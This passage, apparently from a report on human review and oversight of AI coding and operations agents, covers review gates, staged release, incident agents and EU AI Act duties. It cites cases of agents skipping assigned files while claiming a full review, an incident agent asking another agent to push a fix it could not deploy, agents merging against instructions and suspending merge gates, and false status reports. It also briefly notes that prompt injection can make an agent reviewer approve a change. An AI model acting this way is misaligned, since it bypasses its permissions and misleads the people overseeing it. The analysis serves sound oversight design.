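If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the mistakes that the author tends to make. Monperrus accepts this risk and suggests using several reviewing agents, based on different models, that must all agree. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same defects. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their misses are unrelated, 4% of defects get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the defects that the first one missed, 10% get past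 both.

Different models can still miss the same problem, because they may all work from the same information. If the ticket contains only a report that the exported file is empty, the separate agents that write the fix, write the tests and review both may never consider whose orders belong in the file. A colleague might remember an earlier complaint about whose orders were included. People can also miss the same problem, especially if everyone on the team learned the system from the same person.

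Agents assigned to review code may also skip some of it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. A company could catch some of these omissions by having the merge gate check which files the agent opened, although opening a file doesn't guarantee a useful review.

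Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study shows that adding agents doesn't ensure that any of them will use the evidence they have. It can't show how often a reviewing agent would catch a defect, because it looked only at failures and most of the runs involved answering questions rather than reviewing code.

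Agent reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, a code comment or variable name can contain a hidden instruction to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

### Accountability and lost understanding

When an agent approves a change that causes harm, there may be no person who decided the change was acceptable. Monperrus would keep a named person for regulated code but argues that ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release. But some harms first become visible in the details of the code. For example, a plan to repair an order export would probably not mention which customers' orders the query returns.

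Requiring a second person's approval doesn't solve this if that person lacks the time or information to judge the change. One developer told Newman and colleagues about trying to coach an author's agent through review comments, and felt that responsibility had moved from authors to reviewers. A company could instead hold the developer who requested the change responsible for understanding it. Some practitioners in the material Agarwal and colleagues collected argue that reviews improve when a team stops accepting "the AI did it" as an excuse. Holding the developer responsible would give them a reason to read the code, but without a second reviewer the company would lose the separation of duties.

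The objection about understanding concerns purposes of review other than finding defects. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory from the causes and effects that practitioners described. According to this theory, shallow review leaves developers understanding their own code less well, which the researchers call comprehension debt. This makes the next change harder to review well, so understanding declines further. The theory is based on what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as claims for others to test.

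Monperrus replies that agents can explain code whenever someone asks, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to start. Explanations on demand help less when a developer doesn't know that the export code has changed and so has no reason to ask. The Microsoft survey supports the concern about mentoring more clearly than the concern about understanding the code, since respondents were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their knowledge of it.

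### Which premises the evidence reaches

The claim about capacity is the best supported of the claims for ending mandatory review. The company that He and colleagues studied could not review its additional code as it had before, and more than twice as many developers in the Microsoft survey said keeping up had become harder as said it had become easier. Other companies may have fewer agents or more reviewers, but neither study suggests that human review grows automatically with the amount of code.

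There is also good evidence that people miss defects in agents' code, but the claim that human review provides "no genuine assurance" is too strong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 39% of defects that had passed the tests, even though few were advanced programmers. Review this unreliable can still be valuable where each defect is expensive.

The evidence that agents review as well as people is weaker. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve real problems from public software projects. The best scores rose from about 2% to more than 70% in roughly two years. But the benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's code passes the project's tests, and reviewers need to find what the tests miss. Monperrus presents no new experiment but also cites studies in which AI review comments were about as good as those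 of trained reviewers. This doesn't show that agents catch the same serious defects as people. A fairer comparison would have agents and experienced team members look for the same silent defects in code the team maintains.

The claim about cost depends on what a person adds after the tests and the AI review. As before, a review is worth its cost if q × p × L > c, but p is now the chance that a serious defect remains by then, and q is the share of those defects that the person catches. Suppose one change in 200 still has a serious defect, a person would catch 40% of these, and each would cost $20,000. Human review then prevents an average loss of $40 per change, which doesn't justify an hour of a developer's time at $100. If a defect in the payment system would cost $500,000, the same review prevents an average loss of $1,000. Monperrus gives no measurements of p, q or L, so the conclusion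 that human review already costs more than it saves is an estimate. The calculation leaves out what the reviewer learns, which may help with a later incident.

These numbers are a reason to keep human review for some changes and drop it for others, which is close to what Monperrus proposes and far from StrongDM's rule. It is hard to recognise which changes need review. The export repair is a small bug fix, which Monperrus would normally leave to agents, but a mistake in it could disclose customers' private data. A company that sorts changes by type or size would let the repair through without review. Requiring a person to review any change to code that handles customer data would prevent that, as long as the agent can't edit the rule or decide which files it covers.

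## Releasing changes and running systems with agents

Some faults appear only when customers use the new code, no matter who reviews the export repair. A team can limit the damage by releasing a change to a few customers first and withdrawing it if it fails. Companies also let agents investigate failures in production and sometimes repair them, so the engineer on call may be supervising an agent while customers wait for a fix.

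### Staged release

Suppose the export service receives 1,000 requests a second, and a new version fails 2% of the requests it handles. Releasing that version to everyone would cause 12,000 failed requests in ten minutes, while giving it 1% of the traffic would cause 120.

Most of the reduction in failed requests comes after the monitoring software detects the fault. If the software needs 12 failures to distinguish the fault from ordinary errors, it will have them in under a second at full release and in a minute at 1%, so the same number of requests will have failed by then. After that, each minute that people spend deciding, or that the rollback takes, adds 1,200 failed requests at full release but only 12 at 1%.

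The software has to measure the new version separately, because at 1% of traffic this fault raises the whole service's error rate by only 0.02 percentage points, which ordinary variation could hide. Rare faults also take longer to appear in a small release. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would appear about every 100 seconds at full release but about every 2.8 hours at 1%. A team that widened the release after ten minutes would have only a 6% chance of seeing it.

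AWS's *OPS06-BP08 Automate testing and rollback* (2022) recommends testing each release automatically and returning to the last working version if the results are wrong. It warns against waiting until the release is complete to start testing, because customers may already have lost service by then. In a more recent example, AWS describes its own agent reviewing a change to the tax calculation at checkout. The agent recommends releasing the change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen users, starting with internal test accounts and then 5% of production traffic. AWS also advises releasing changes to an agent's instructions in stages, because new wording can alter its behaviour as much as new code can.

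Automatic health checks catch only what they measure. If the repaired export button gives one customer another customer's orders, every request succeeds and the error rate stays at zero. The team would need a check that compares the customer number on each order with the account that requested the file to halt that release.

### What a rollback can't undo

A new version that receives only a small share of traffic can still do widespread damage. It usually uses the same database as the old version, so a faulty clean-up routine in a version serving 1% of requests could delete every customer's old exports. Rolling back the code would not bring the files back. The team would have to restore a backup, and would lose whatever customers had added since the backup was made.

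If the new version writes a password to a public log, a rollback prevents further leaks, but anyone who copied the password can still use it. The team has to replace the password and find out who used it in the meantime. If the new version emails customers the wrong files, the team can only send a correction and ask them to delete what they received. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* acknowledges that teams can't roll back every change, and advises them to share records of changes with other teams so that they can diagnose a failure faster. A team can also postpone the irreversible step, for example by releasing the new export code now and deleting the old files a week later.

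Restoring an agent to an earlier point has the same limits. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. An ordinary program can attach the same identifier to every retry, so the receiving service recognises duplicates. An agent writes a new request each time, which may not match the old identifier. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

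Stopping an agent quickly prevents it from taking further actions. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold. But commands the agent has already sent may keep running, and a half-finished repair can leave the system in a worse state than no repair.

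The systems that the agent changes should also be able to reject its requests. Jarmak describes an agent that keeps trying to make changes because it never learns that another agent has taken over its task. To block those changes, the target system can check a number that goes up each time the task changes hands, and reject any request that carries an old number. The same check would protect an engineer who takes over from an agent. A chat message is a poor substitute because a busy agent may not read it immediately. AWS's *Document history*, for example, describes a queue that holds messages to a running investigation until the agent is between reasoning steps.

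### An incident with an agent on duty

Suppose the export fault gets through the staged release and sets off an alarm at 2 a.m., when it is causing 2% of all requests to fail. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a small program that receives such an alarm, signs its details to prove where they came from, and sends them to AWS's agent, which starts investigating.

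At this point the on-call engineer needs to know which service is failing, how many customers it affects and whether anyone has just released a change. If the fault began with a release that the team can safely reverse, the engineer should usually roll it back before anyone knows the cause. If the team waited ten minutes for a diagnosis, another 12,000 requests would fail.

If a rollback doesn't help, the agent diagnoses the fault by reading logs, measurements and recent code changes. Requests keep failing in the meantime, but an agent with read-only access can't easily make the fault worse, so the engineer has nothing to approve. The engineer needs to know which evidence supports the agent's explanation and what the agent has not yet checked.

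Read-only access restricts an agent less if it can ask another agent to act. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an incident agent at the company that can read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must cover which other agents it can reach.

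Next, the agent proposes a repair. Infrastructure as Code, a blog about managing servers with code, reports on a July 2026 retreat for software practitioners. Participants broadly agreed that agents were good at diagnosing problems, but did not yet trust them to choose a repair. Some objected even to agents suggesting repairs, because a suggestion can narrow the engineer's attention to one solution. An engineer can reduce that risk by looking at the evidence before reading the proposal.

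The engineer then has to know what the repair would change, how to reverse it and what else is happening in the system. AWS gives the example of an agent that doubles the memory allocated to a program that keeps running out of it. This works well when little else is happening but may not during a release.

About 6,000 requests would fail during five minutes of checking, but a bad repair can easily cause more failures. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent proposes restarting a service and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. If a restart interrupted the whole export service for that long, 30,000 to 60,000 requests would fail, as many as the original fault causes in 25 to 50 minutes.

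After approving a repair, the engineer needs to know which measurement should improve and how soon. AWS's agent carries out a repair plan one stage at a time, and the engineer can stop the plan or roll back its changes. The pause between stages gives the engineer time to check whether the previous stage worked.

If the agent may repair a service without approval, the engineer has no time to intervene before it acts. A restart, for example, would probably be over before someone woken by the alarm had signed in. That person would then need to know what the agent did, whether it worked and how to stop it from doing more. The main human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses which repairs the agent can make alone. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) would limit that permission to known, low-risk and reversible actions, such as collecting logs or preparing a rollback. *Infrastructure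 as Code* mentions a managed database that enlarges its own disk, which has worked for years because the provider built a narrow and reliable mechanism for that one action.

### Approval modes at AWS and Microsoft

AWS (2026) announced the general release of its DevOps Agent in March. It could investigate incidents but could not change customers' AWS systems until 25 August. AWS renamed it Ops Agent in December. Microsoft's equivalent is the Azure SRE Agent. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.

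| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data about systems | No approval | No approval |
| Changing infrastructure | A person approves each change | A person approves each change in Review mode, and nobody does in Autonomous mode |
| Deleting infrastructure | The agent refuses, even with approval | The same as for other changes |

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the AWS arrangement on two deliberately broken systems. The standard role's very broad permissions only set an upper limit on what the agent can do. When a person approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials for that operation alone, provided it is on a list AWS maintains.

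In Takayama's first test, someone had removed the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule, but AWS blocked the change because it was not on the list of allowed changes. An engineer who relies on the agent therefore still needs the access and knowledge to finish a repair by hand. In the second test, a network route was missing. The agent requested approval, Takayama gave it, and the service recovered.

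Companies can also connect the AWS agent to other agents. AWS has published a design in which Kiro, the agent in the disputed AWS Cost Explorer interruption, turns a repair plan into a pull request. Deployment starts when a person approves the pull request, and AWS describes that approval as the only human step between the alarm and the deployed fix.

According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, but this setting applies only if a response plan, which sets out how to handle a type of incident, has no mode of its own. New response plans default to Autonomous mode. A team that accepted both defaults could have an agent that repairs production without asking for approval, provided its account has the necessary permissions. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents.

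Even in Review mode, the agent asks for approval only before it changes Azure infrastructure. It can send an email or post in the company chat without asking, though nobody can reliably take back a message. Teams have to set up separate controls for these actions. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* also describes a ReadOnly mode for agents that should never act.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching it to Autonomous for the types of incident where people consistently approve its proposals. If one type occurs three times a week, the team would have at most 12 cases. That is even weaker evidence than the 20 clean deployments in Kang's scheme, particularly because people approve most requests anyway. A team should also check whether each repair fixed the cause and whether the fault came back.

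### How often agents repair faults

*SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents realistic system failures, measured diagnosis and repair separately. Agents repaired 68–89% of the failures they diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent, and 22–62% of those they initially misdiagnosed. After a wrong diagnosis, some succeeded by applying a standard remedy for the symptom without understanding the cause, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else.

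A successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. If a defect in a program's code makes it run out of memory, a restart will clear the alarm, but the program will fail again a few hours later. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent correctly diagnoses 50 of 100 faults and repairs 40 of them, and also repairs 20 of the 50 it misdiagnosed. A third of its 60 successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

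The results also show that between 11% and 32% of repairs failed even when the diagnosis was correct, so a correct diagnosis doesn't justify an automatic repair. An agent can reasonably try several remedies on a benchmark, but in production each failed attempt may affect customers. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores whether an agent collected the evidence needed for its diagnosis. Because an agent can name the right cause by luck, an engineer deciding on a repair would benefit from the same information.

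### Taking over from an agent

The engineer's job is harder if the agent has been working alone. Suppose it restarts two servers, changes a setting and calls the engineer 20 minutes after the alarm. The system is no longer in the state that set off the alarm, and the logs mix the original fault with the effects of the agent's actions. The engineer has to work out what happened mostly from the agent's account, and may have had little recent practice at diagnosing faults without an agent's help.

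An agent's account of its work may be wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent reported that a script was missing a login step, although it had already read the part of the script that contained the step. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague where to find some code but sent the question to the wrong person. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and an engineer who trusted that report would have waited too.

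Several proposals specify what an agent should give the person who takes over its task. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists the original request, the full log, any partial results, the state of the task when it failed and a summary of the agent's reasoning. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) adds the next action, anything blocking it and the limits that still apply. Under CHAP, the person must accept the handover before the task becomes theirs.

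A full log may be too long to read during an incident, so the engineer needs a short account with links to the evidence. For the export fault, it might be: "Since 02:00, 2% of export requests have failed, all on the new version. I restarted two servers at 02:10 and failures continued. I suspect the database connection limit but have not tested this. I have changed nothing else. The next step is to roll back, which needs your approval." The engineer can check the failures and restarts against the monitoring records in a minute or two, and knows that the connection limit is only a guess.

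Human teams have found ways to keep such accounts up to date. *Passing the Baton* (2026) studied shift handovers in security incident teams. One team used its notes from the day as the handover, so nobody had to write an end-of-shift summary. The person in charge of another handover procedure wanted entries to carry over to each new handover until someone removed them. Some shifts also overlapped. An agent could keep a similar running record, and the engineer could read the original measurements while the agent was still available to answer questions.

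No published study seems to have measured how quickly or accurately engineers take over from an operations agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a field study in which an agent worked on every incident for a team of eight on-call engineers during an eight-week phase. The engineers remained the decision-makers, but the study concerned updates to runbooks, the written instructions for handling known problems, and did not test sudden takeovers.

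A team could run its own test of "takeoverability", an idea from *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, during a practice incident. An engineer would have to establish the current state of the system, get the necessary permissions, stop any risky agents and restore service. The team could put one mistake in the agent's account and time how long the engineer takes to find it. It could also leave the first call unanswered to test another question from the paper, whether the system can continue safely or wait in a controlled state if the responsible person is temporarily unavailable.

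The time an engineer needs to take over can then help determine how much traffic a new version should receive. At full release, the 2% fault would cause 24,000 requests to fail during a 20-minute takeover. A team willing to accept 500 failures would keep the new version at about 2% of traffic until it had run long enough for the checks to detect such a fault. This limit works only for harm that grows with traffic, so a change that could delete shared data needs a separate one.

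### From human review to measurement

A company that is confident enough in these later controls might let changes merge with less human review. Anthropic, the web-hosting company Vercel and the customer-service software company Intercom have done this for some code. They still check changes before merging them, but software now does some of the checking that people used to do.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a code repository with more than 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them, and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. People had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, so some of the removed reviews may have added little. The shorter merge time doesn't show whether more faults reached customers.

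At Intercom, a merged change reaches production in 12 minutes on average. Intercom argues that frequent, small releases are safer because engineers can find and roll back a fault more easily. According to Clinton, AI approves 19% of Intercom's pull requests, and deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code fell by 35%. Downtime per deployment therefore fell by about two-thirds. But people still approved most changes, so other improvements may explain much of the result.

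Anthropic's position on who approves code has changed. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's review tool, described approving a pull request as "still a human call". In Clinton's later account, Claude reviews and merges some code, while people review regulated or critical code. Anthropic still requires code review before the merge, at the testing stage. It is also introducing continuous AI scans after the merge, in a staging environment, to find security flaws that appear only when several services interact.

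New AI reviewers at Anthropic start in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve their comments. Staff also try to get malicious changes past them. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This estimate may be too high for new bugs, because the reviewing agents can draw on records of past incidents.

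People at Anthropic also review a sample of the automated approvals, with more weight on risky changes. Sampling can reveal common problems but is poor at finding rare ones. Suppose one approved change in 200 has a serious defect, the company reviews 5% of approvals at random, and reviewers catch 40% of the defects they see. Out of 10,000 approvals, 50 would have serious defects, and reviewers would find about one of them. Weighting the sample towards risky changes would help, but customers may already be using a change by the time someone reviews it.

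When measurement replaces a reviewer, someone has to decide in advance what to measure. Clinton describes tests for rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data". Such a test could stop the faulty export repair before release, even if nobody read the code. A reviewer might also notice that the new file leaves out cancelled orders, which the finance team needs. A test would catch the omission only if someone had thought to write the requirement down.

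## Showing who decided: records, audits and legal duties

If the finance team finds that the repaired export leaves out cancelled orders, someone will ask who approved the change. GitHub records which account approved it, which exact version of the code was approved and when. The record doesn't show whether the account's owner read the code, glanced at it or left the decision to an agent.

Separation of duties depends on knowing who made each decision. A company adopts the rule so that one person's mistake or fraud can't reach customers unless a second person misses it or takes part. Software enforces the rule by comparing accounts, which works only if each account represents one person. If an agent writes a change under one developer's account and another agent approves it under a colleague's, the record looks the same as if two people had done the work.

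### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often agents submitted approvals at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji is the company's technical lead and works with two engineers. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents, partly by inference.

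Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged changes, both through Manji's GitHub account. No agent had an account of its own. The merge gate required passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's, so an agent using Manji's account could approve any pull request an engineer had opened.

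From 3 October, the team kept the gate switched on. Over the next two weeks, 263 pull requests entered the main branch, not counting a bot's routine library updates, and all of them met the gate. Manji used saved transcripts of the agents' sessions to trace the approvals:

| Source of the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, usually through an agent | 185 |
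| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent's work | 57 |
| Manji's account, through an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

In 71 merges (27%), an agent submitted the only valid approval. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji didn't record which, so nobody can now establish how many of the 71 a person decided. In 57 of the 71, agents had also worked on the change, and may have handled it from start to finish under two people's names.

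Agents may have helped review the other 192 merges. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews before the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals.

Manji studied a very small company while managing its two engineers and directing many of its agents. Manji also chose which incidents to record and used Claude for the analysis and drafting. Client confidentiality prevents the company from releasing the transcripts for others to check. Manji compared a random sample of 15 approvals with the transcripts and all 15 matched, but a sample that small rules out only an error rate above about 18%. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. But any company whose agents share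 people's accounts can end up with approvals that it can't attribute.

### Checking the gate afterwards

GitHub had enforced the gate for only part of the twelve weeks, so Manji recomputed it from the stored records. A merge passed if it met both of these conditions:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that the team merged, and that account had not replaced the approval with a later review or had it dismissed.
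- The latest run of the required tests on that same revision, among runs that started before the merge, had also finished and passed before the merge.

Suppose a colleague approves the export repair at 10:00, the agent edits it again at 10:05, and the team merges it at 10:10. The merge fails the first condition because the colleague approved an older version. If the colleague approves again at 10:08 but the tests finish at 10:12, the merge fails the second condition even if the tests pass, because the team merged before it had the result.

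| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, until 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

During the set-up period, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges had none. In the transition period, agents used Manji's administrator rights to suspend the gate for individual merges, mostly during an urgent security repair. In one case, a script removed the approval requirement, merged a change and restored the requirement ten seconds later. A merge script also recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they had not, because it read a summary of the results instead of the required test.

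The six exceptions after 3 October were merges between working branches, which the gate didn't cover. An agent had combined seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of them had out-of-date approvals, and their tests had not yet started. An engineer later approved the combined change, and it passed its tests before it entered the main branch. The company had chosen to check only merges into the main branch, so the agent broke no rule.

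Manji's check needs only about a thousand read-only requests for 786 pull requests, so a team could run it on a schedule. The check would reveal merges made while the gate was off, but not the problem with the 71 approvals, because those met both conditions.

Written instructions did little to close these gaps. In August, Manji told an agent to research a question and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Manji found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Corrections after incidents like this became standing rules in files for later sessions to read. Of 45 such rules, a technical mechanism fully backed 3 and partly backed 7. The other 35 were only written instructions. Manji classified the rules with a model's help, and nobody repeated the classification independently.

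### Recording the decision as well as the account

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, which would at least show which approvals came from software. But GitHub uses a single permission for opening and reviewing pull requests, so an agent with its own account might still satisfy the approval requirement. Since September 2026, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count toward that requirement.

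The gate therefore has to count only people's approvals. A team can list the people responsible for the code in a GitHub code-owners file and require approval from one of them. Agents could still open, review and merge changes, but their approvals wouldn't count. Only people could change the gate or the list.

The record of the decision also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. If an agent writes "approved by Manji" in a log, the entry shows only what the agent wrote. An approval from Manji's own account is better evidence, provided no agent holds the login. For the export repair, the agent might open the change under its own name, and a colleague would approve it from an account the agent can't access. The record would then show that a person made the decision, though not how carefully.

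A team should also define what an approval means, so that someone investigating a fault a year later doesn't have to guess. At Bashi AI, according to one engineer, an approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line.

Three days after the study period ended, agents at Bashi AI still worked through Manji's account. Manji planned to introduce separate identities before the company's audit but had not tested them. In under three weeks, Manji's account had given 86 approvals to colleagues' changes, all submitted by an agent. The change to separate identities would also take up someone's time, because a person would have to make about six such decisions every working day.

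### What auditors and financial regulators ask for

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which tests a company's controls in areas such as security and confidentiality against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Under CC8.1, the criterion for changes, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji notes that the criterion doesn't prescribe review by two people. Bashi AI chose a second person's approval as its evidence, but another company could choose a different control.

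That freedom doesn't help a company whose records misdescribe the control it chose. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. The auditor would probably assume that the technical lead had approved them. Manji therefore plans to use the system description that the auditor receives to disclose the agents' role, and proposes a separate record showing that someone with authority made each decision.

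Manji also expects an auditor to treat emergency changes differently from ordinary ones, and to distinguish late approval under a recorded emergency procedure from no approval. In the transition period, 17 merges into protected branches broke the company's own rule. People approved 13 afterwards and never approved the other 4. No auditor has yet assessed Bashi AI's evidence, so Manji's expectations are untested.

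Financial regulators can require a person to be involved in particular decisions. Kang cites a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for strategic functions, including opening accounts and approving credit or transfers. Kang also lists regulators in Singapore, the UK and the US that require human oversight of high-impact decisions made with AI.

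These rules concern AI that helps make a decision about a customer. Kang extends them to agents that write the code behind such decisions. The extension is reasonable, because an agent's mistake in changing the rule that rejects loan applications could affect every applicant. But it is Kang's interpretation, and a regulator might examine only the finished lending system. Kang also claims that the bank remains responsible for its production code, whether a person or an agent wrote it. This is easier to accept, because the bank chose to run the code.

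Kang's own scheme bars the agent that wrote the code from approving its deployment. For the most sensitive code, the bank would keep the reviewer's identity, the times of the review, the decision and its reasons, any changes the reviewer made, and a signed authorisation to deploy. Kang links these records cryptographically to make later tampering detectable. That wouldn't have solved the problem at Bashi AI, because an agent that can use a person's signing key can produce a valid signature for a decision the person never made.

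### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises what the overseers must be able to do. They must understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

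Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use can have both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

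Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Claude Code deleted Bashi AI's transcripts after about 30 days. If a coding agent were high-risk and its transcripts counted as logs, a company that left this retention setting unchanged would lose them about five months too early.

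Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 92* page, this doesn't replace other duties to inform or consult workers. National law might therefore require a company to consult its developers about a coding agent even if the agent isn't high-risk.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how closely a person must follow what an agent does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes permission (blocking forbidden actions) from authority (having the right person make an informed judgement before a consequential action). It interprets Article 14 as requiring authority, decided case by case, and argues that no existing system for controlling agents provides it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets oversight as a human on the loop, who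 can step in without taking part in every decision. It argues that someone who actually monitors a system may protect people better than someone who approves each decision as a formality.

The wording of Article 14 allows for either prior approval or monitoring, because it ties oversight measures to risk and autonomy. An agent that deletes customer records might need a person's approval first, while monitoring could be enough for one that sorts error messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues, however, that Article 14 presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The agent at Bashi AI that merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds left little time for anyone to use a stop button.

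Records are limited evidence that a company has met these duties. An authority can easily check that a company assigned an overseer and held a training course, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls such procedure a poor proxy for oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can satisfy the duty to record events without proving that anyone could have intervened. For example, a log might show that an agent restarted the export service at 02:10, but not whether the engineer had received the proposal or could have stopped the restart.

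### When the duties begin, and which agents they cover

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate. Until the relevant date, a company that deploys a high-risk operations agent has no duties under Articles 14 and 26, although it may have others under its contracts, financial rules or employment law.

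Most coding agents will probably stay outside the high-risk class even after those dates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use on a closed list. The list covers eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not general software development. A general-purpose agent doesn't become high-risk just by writing the code for a listed system, such as one that assesses individuals' credit, because the agent's own intended purpose is different.

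Under the draft guidelines, a company can't take a system off the high-risk list by adding an approval prompt, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption. The draft also treats a group of agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

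An operations agent could be high-risk if it works in critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud computing, data centres and the domain name system. The draft sets two conditions. The agent must be a safety component, meaning it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage or people from physical harm. The organisation using the agent must also have been formally identified as a critical entity by an EU country.

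The Commission's example of a high-risk system is one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The Commission excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, and systems used only for cybersecurity. An agent that diagnoses a failed export or restarts a server would therefore not normally be high-risk. It probably would be if a critical data-centre operator also relied on it to detect overheating equipment and shut it down before it caught fire.

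Under this approach, an agent could interrupt cloud services for thousands of businesses without being high-risk, because the Commission's draft guidelines concern physical harm, not lost availability. The Act itself may reach further. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's amended definition of a safety component also covers one whose failure endangers people or property. An operator could dispute whether that includes an agent whose mistaken command turns off a cooling system. The draft guidelines are non-binding and date from May, before the July amendments, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

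AI systems used in employment can also be classed as high-risk. The law firm Skadden notes in *AI Act Update* (2026) that the list can cover software that evaluates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their past results. A coding agent that fixes a ticket does neither, but a system that assigns tickets to developers based on how quickly they closed earlier ones might be covered, in which case the employer would have to tell the developers before using it.

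### Whether the responsible person can refuse

Under Article 26, an overseer needs competence, training, authority and support. A company can put all four in a job description and still appoint someone who has no practical way to stop an agent.

Jarmak tests human gates against four conditions from a framework by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to stop or change the agent's action and see the evidence before the action takes effect. They need enough freedom from deadlines and forced defaults to use their own judgement, and they must intend to do the job. A person who lacks any of these may have little effect on what the agent does.

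Power to refuse is the easiest to test, but it can fail without the reviewer noticing. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes made by agents on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes went through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer could have blocked them by requesting changes, but writing a condition in the approval did not block them.

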